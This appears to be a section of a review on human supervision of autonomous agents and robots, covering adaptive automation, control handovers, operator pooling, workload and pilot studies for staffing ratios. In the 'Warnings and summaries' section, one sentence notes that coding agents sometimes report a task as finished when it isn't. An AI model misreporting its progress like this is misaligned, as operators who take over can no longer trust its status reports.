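The simplest design gives the agent some stages of a task and the human the rest. In the lunar arm experiment, most of the time saved came from grasping, and people placed rocks more accurately under manual control when the target was small. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* therefore recommends keeping manual control for the stages that need precision.

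The experiment didn't test having an agent grasp each rock and a human place it. Based on the published times, this would take about 31 seconds per rock if the extra time for precision all came from the placing stage, compared with 52 seconds entirely by hand and 19 under supervision. It might also keep the human's higher success rate.

The estimate doesn't include the handover. The operator would take over the joystick with a rock already in the gripper, have to work out how it was sitting, and carry some residual load after the switch. One handover per rock may still be worthwhile, but splitting the task into ten pieces that alternate between agent and operator probably isn't.

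The division of work should also depend on the target. All 144 easy placements succeeded in both modes, so the operator can leave the whole job to the arm when the target is easy. A good rule is to give the agent a stage if that lowers the operator's load without adding serious errors. To apply it, a designer has to measure errors, time and workload separately for each stage.

### Adaptive automation

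A fixed division of work can't respond when an operator suddenly gets busy. *Adaptive automation* changes who does what during the work. Designers want this because, according to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, too little work can be as disastrous as too much, since attention slips. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, list the usual triggers as critical events, the operator's performance, predictions from a model, body signals, or a mixture of these.

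Some experiments switch between automation and manual control on a schedule. In Kaber and Endsley (2004), *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, people ran a simulated control task while monitoring a gauge. Automation helped with the control task for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley also varied how much the automation did while it was on, and compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. A dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports 30 participants.

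How much the automation did was the main influence on performance and situation awareness, while the share of time it was on mainly affected workload and the gauge task. People performed best with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness, but this neither improved performance nor reduced workload. When the automation was on for more of the time, people felt their workload was lower and monitored the gauge better.

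A designer can't just combine the best value of each setting, because the low level of automation was not the best choice when automation ran longest. The switching also followed a timetable regardless of how busy people were, so the experiment can't show whether switching at the right moment helps.

### Help at the right moment

Cabrall and colleagues tested the timing directly. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h along a road with no traffic. Six times in each drive of just under six minutes, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, and they had to look at the player while doing it. An eye tracker recorded whether they were looking at the road on the screen. Everyone drove in three conditions, in counterbalanced order:

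- Manual: the driver steered the whole time.
- Backup: the driver steered, but the automation took over once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The driver got the steering back after looking at the screen for a total of 4.5 seconds. Another 1.5 seconds of looking away restarted the count.
- Forced: the automation steered while the driver watched the road. Once the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, it switched off and the driver had to steer. It came back on after 4.5 seconds of looking at the screen, and a glance away of a third of a second restarted the count.

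| Median, except for time and preference | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time automation steered | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

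The forced condition had more than three times as much automation as the backup condition, yet drivers found it as much work as steering the whole way themselves. The automation steered on the easy stretches and returned control when the driver's hands and eyes were busy with a CD. In the backup condition, it steered during the hard moments instead. Kaber and Endsley found that more automated time meant less workload, but that evidently doesn't hold when the automation stops while the driver is busy with another task.

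Cabrall and colleagues report that in 2017, makers of partially automated cars commonly returned control to inattentive drivers. The rationale is that if a car needs constant supervision, steering for drivers who look away rewards them for not supervising. In the experiment, returning control didn't deter inattention, since people seemed to look away slightly more when control was forced back to them than when they drove manually.

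Part of the forced condition's poor result came from the equipment. The steering wheel didn't move while the automation was steering, so the car's wheels jumped to match it when the driver took control. A steering wheel that turned with the car's wheels would have prevented this. The same mismatch can occur between a joystick and a robot arm.

Backup's success also depended on the automation never failing. Drivers looked away most in this condition, which is harmless only if the automation always takes over in time. Even with automation that never failed, backup wasn't perfectly safe. A car about two metres wide starts to leave a five-metre lane when it is 1.5 metres off centre, and by that measure at least half of the drivers left the lane in every condition, including backup.

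### Choosing a trigger

Other experiments also favour adaptive automation. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation lowered workload by about half a standard deviation compared with manual work or fixed automation. The gains were greatest when the operator's state triggered the switch, and smallest and least consistent when the operator's performance triggered it. This is probably because a takeover prompted by a mistake can feel like a punishment, and it comes only once things have started to go wrong.

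These averages are rough. Johnson's confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload are all exactly ±0.25, which would be an odd coincidence in real data.

A trigger based on the operator's state also depends on how accurately the sensor measures that state. An eye tracker can detect fairly reliably whether someone is looking at a screen. Emotion is much harder to detect, and the two-arm robot system that responded to signs of stress usually misidentified people's emotional state. Liang and colleagues found that people whose help was triggered by signs of stress had fewer negative feelings during the first task than people whose help depended on the geometry of the task, but were slightly less satisfied overall.

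If the sensor is unreliable, the machine could offer help and let the operator accept or decline it. This adds a decision at a busy moment, but the operator always knows who is in control. Three drivers in Cabrall and colleagues' study said they would rather switch control themselves.

### Separate groups or a shared pool

When there are several operators, each can look after a separate group of agents, or they can all share one queue. Suppose there are four operators and requests arrive at random. Handling times average 30 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. Each operator is busy 75% of the time. With separate groups, a request waits on average

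wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 30 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 90 seconds

In a pool, the next free operator takes the request that has waited longest. If P is the probability that all the operators are busy, the average wait is

wait = P × handling time / (operators × (1 − busy share))

The Erlang C formula from queueing theory gives P as 0.51 here, so the wait is 0.51 × 30 / (4 × 0.25), or about 15 seconds. The wait is so much shorter because a request no longer waits for one busy operator while another is idle.

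However, an operator in a pool knows each agent less well. If a delivery drone calls someone who has never seen its route, that person may need a few extra seconds to find out what it was doing:

| Arrangement | Average handling time | Operators busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 30 s | 75% | 90 s |
| Pool of four | 30 s | 75% | 15 s |
| Pool of four, less familiar agents | 35 s | 87.5% | 52 s |
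| Pool of four, still less familiar agents | 37 s | 92.5% | 103 s |

Adding five seconds of handling time more than triples the pool's wait, and adding seven makes the wait longer than with separate groups. At 40 seconds, the operators can't keep up and the queue grows without limit.

The 35-second pool also shows that shorter waits can come with a heavier workload for operators. The agents wait 52 seconds instead of 90, but the operators are busy 87.5% of the time instead of 75%. A company that measured only waiting times would see an improvement and miss the extra work for operators.

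### What happens when people share robots

In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared pooling robots with dividing them between two operators. They tested 24 pairs of people, and each pair used 24 simulated robots to find disaster victims. In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots, and in the other half both people could see and control all 24.

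Pairs who shared the robots reported less workload than the other pairs and found about as many victims. The difference was mainly in the ratings of the partner who reported the higher workload, while the other partner's ratings were about the same in both groups. This suggests that partners helped each other when one got busy. Pairs who shared the robots also talked more, about 178 seconds per session compared with 53.

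The evidence for lower workload is weaker than the reported p = 0.042 suggests. The reported effect size implies that the test treated 144 ratings as independent, although they came from 48 people in 24 pairs.

Studies of performance don't clearly favour pools either. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), people with their own robots searched slightly larger areas than those sharing a pool but found no more victims. The results in *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) favoured sharing. In *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues), 52 people guided robot swarms in pairs, and being able to share robots didn't necessarily raise their scores.

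Pooling work in a shared queue can lengthen waits. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* examined records from a hospital emergency department and found that waits were 9% shorter, and stays 17% shorter, when each doctor had a separate queue of patients. One plausible reason is that doctors move patients along faster when nobody else will take the next one. In Gao and colleagues' computer model, pools balanced the work better when one operator's robots needed much more help than the other's, but separate groups did better when requests were evenly spread and one member of the pool slacked off.

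A mixed arrangement is therefore worth trying, in which each operator has a regular group of agents and colleagues take a request only when its usual operator is busy. Most requests would then reach someone who knows the agent. Some pairs of operators in Gao and colleagues' study did something like this without being told to, dividing the robots by number or location but staying free to help each other.

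Working apart also increases a team's workload and slows it down. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs carried out a simulated rescue in a nuclear power station, with one person steering a drone and the other a ground robot. When both partners could see all the camera views, their average NASA-TLX workload score was 38.2 in the same room and 57.7 apart, and the job took 293 seconds in the same room and 352 apart. When partners in the same room could see only their own robot's camera, it took 385 seconds.

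These people were steering, so they had to coordinate much more closely than supervisors who answer separate requests. Still, a pool of supervisors spread over several cities may not work as well as one in a single room.

### Whether load falls or moves

Automation that helps one member of a crew could leave more work for the others. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) describes an experiment with 40 teams of six people. Each team had a convoy of three simulated vehicles, with a driver and a lookout in each. Everyone searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians, and the lookouts also watched a tablet for matching shapes.

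Each team did four 16-minute drives in random order. In one, people had no help. In another, the vehicles drove themselves, but drivers had to stay ready to take over. In a third, software alerted the lookout in the lead vehicle when it detected a target. In the fourth, teams had both kinds of help.

After each drive, people filled in a modified NASA-TLX that replaced the performance and frustration ratings with the demands of monitoring one's performance and controlling one's emotions. Averaging the six published ratings gives these scores:

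| | Drivers | Lookouts | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41.2 | 48.1 | 44.7 |
| Target detection | 40.4 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 31.5 | 48.0 | 39.7 |
| Both | 33.0 | 48.6 | 40.8 |

Self-driving vehicles lowered the team's average workload rating by about five points, entirely because drivers' ratings fell. Lookouts' ratings barely changed. Stevenson writes that automation "inadvertently shifts more burden onto the Lookouts", but these ratings don't support that. Neither do lookouts' scores on a separate questionnaire about the load of working as a team, which were slightly lower when the vehicles drove themselves.

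When the driving was automated, the team's workload fell but became less equal. The lookouts, who already had the harder job, got no relief, and the gap between them and the drivers grew from 7 points to more than 16. One reason for automating the driving was to free drivers' attention for the search. They may have searched more, but if so, the lookouts' job didn't feel lighter. Drivers' ratings for monitoring their own performance fell from 58 to 39, which could mean that they relaxed instead. Stevenson reports only ratings, so we don't know whether the teams found more targets.

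The detection software didn't lower workload for either group. Only one lookout in three received its alerts, so a small benefit to that person might not show in the average. The lead lookout also had to confirm every target on a second tablet, with or without the software.

To help the lookouts, a designer would have to reassign a job as well as automate one. For example, drivers could take over the shape-matching task whenever the vehicles drove themselves. This would use the drivers' spare capacity but leave them less ready to take the wheel, so it would need its own test.

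### Warnings and summaries

A warning before a takeover gives the operator time to reach the controls and understand the situation. But an agent can only warn of trouble it can predict, and the earlier it has to predict, the more false alarms it will raise.

How the warning reaches the operator matters as much as its length. In the forced condition of the driving experiment, a bar on the dashboard turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the driver had to steer. The bar changed because the driver was looking away from the screen, so the driver was unlikely to see it. A tone or a vibration would have been better. Cabrall and colleagues didn't vary the length of the warning, so their experiment can't show how much time drivers need.

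Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people videos of simulated journeys by a ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. Participants felt more responsible when the vehicle asked them whether to take over than when it drove without their input, but their mental workload didn't rise significantly. This is mildly encouraging for agent-gated systems, although participants had no vehicle to steer afterwards.

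A short summary of what the agent was doing, what it had tried and why it stopped could also help an operator who takes over. Andersson and Othman propose a recap of what the drone saw, along with an indicator of how old its information is. They based this on their results and earlier research, but didn't test it. The operator needs time to read any summary, and a wrong one could be worse than none. Coding agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't, so a summary should include evidence the operator can check quickly, such as the last camera image.

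### Rest, rotation and practice

The case for rest and rotation comes mainly from research on vigilance. If attention fades after about half an hour of watching a quiet screen, operators should change places or do other work before then. But at each rotation, the new operator needs time to learn what the agents are doing. If this takes 15 minutes of watching alongside the previous operator, the overlap adds 12.5% to staff time with two-hour turns and 50% with half-hour turns.

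A company could reduce this problem by moving people between watching and other work in the same room, where they would still hear what was going on. It could also stagger the changes so that a pool never loses all its experienced operators at once.

Manual practice has better experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator for three half-hour sessions while automation looked after the engines. Participants had to notice when the automation failed, and did so poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some then looked after the engines manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had no manual period.

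The manual period worked both when everyone in a group had it and when only those who had been missing failures did. The second version takes less time, but someone has to measure how well each person monitors. A ten-minute manual period takes up about 11% of a 90-minute session, and the company loses the benefit of the automation during that time.

This result seems to conflict with the driving experiment, where returning control to the human made things worse. Timing probably explains the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people a planned ten-minute period of manual control, while the distracted drivers were given back control halfway through changing a CD. Manual practice should therefore be scheduled for when the operator can concentrate on it.

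The flight experiment tested whether people noticed failures, not whether they kept the skill to deal with them. None of the 35 studies that Johnson pooled measured long-term skill, though two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One of these found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation. Regular practice is a sensible precaution against losing skill, but nobody yet knows how many hours a month are enough.

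### Setting the ratio with a pilot study

A company can't look up how many agents each operator should supervise, because the answer depends on its agents, its operators and how long a failure can safely wait. Fan-out gives an upper limit to start from. A pilot study can then set the ratio from the operators' peak load, the failures they miss and the time agents take to recover:

1. Set the limits before collecting any data. The limit for recovery time is how long a failed agent can wait without causing harm. Workload has no agreed red line, so use the highest load that operators report when they control one agent directly through a difficult episode and still do it well.
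2. Choose several ratios, such as two, four, six and eight agents per operator. Use the real staffing plan and full-length shifts, and vary the order in which operators try the ratios.
3. Plant rare failures at unpredictable times. Include failures that the agent doesn't report, some that occur together and some near the end of the shift.
4. Measure load during and just after each intervention, with a one-question rating and a secondary task. Record each operator's peak as well as the average.
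5. Count missed failures by checking what happened to every planted one. If operators miss none out of 60, the true rate could still be about 5%, so a dangerous kind of failure needs many more trials.
6. Time each recovery from the moment the agent fails until it is working acceptably again. This includes the time before anyone notices. Use the time within which 95% of agents recover, because an average hides the slow ones.
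7. Choose the largest ratio that meets all three limits, and check that it does so for the weaker operators too.

Suppose the limits are a peak load of 70, no missed failures out of 60 and a recovery time of 60 seconds, and the pilot gives these invented results:

| Agents per operator | Peak load | Missed failures, out of 60 | 95% of agents recovered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 0 | 25 s |
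| 4 | 64 | 0 | 45 s |
| 6 | 69 | 2 | 80 s |
| 8 | 84 | 6 | 150 s |

The company should give each operator four agents. With six, operators' peak load stays just within the limit, but it may be that low partly because they didn't notice two of the failures.

The company should repeat the pilot whenever the agents change much, even if they improve. If the agents begin to fail half as often and a manager doubles the number per operator in response, twice as many could fail at once.
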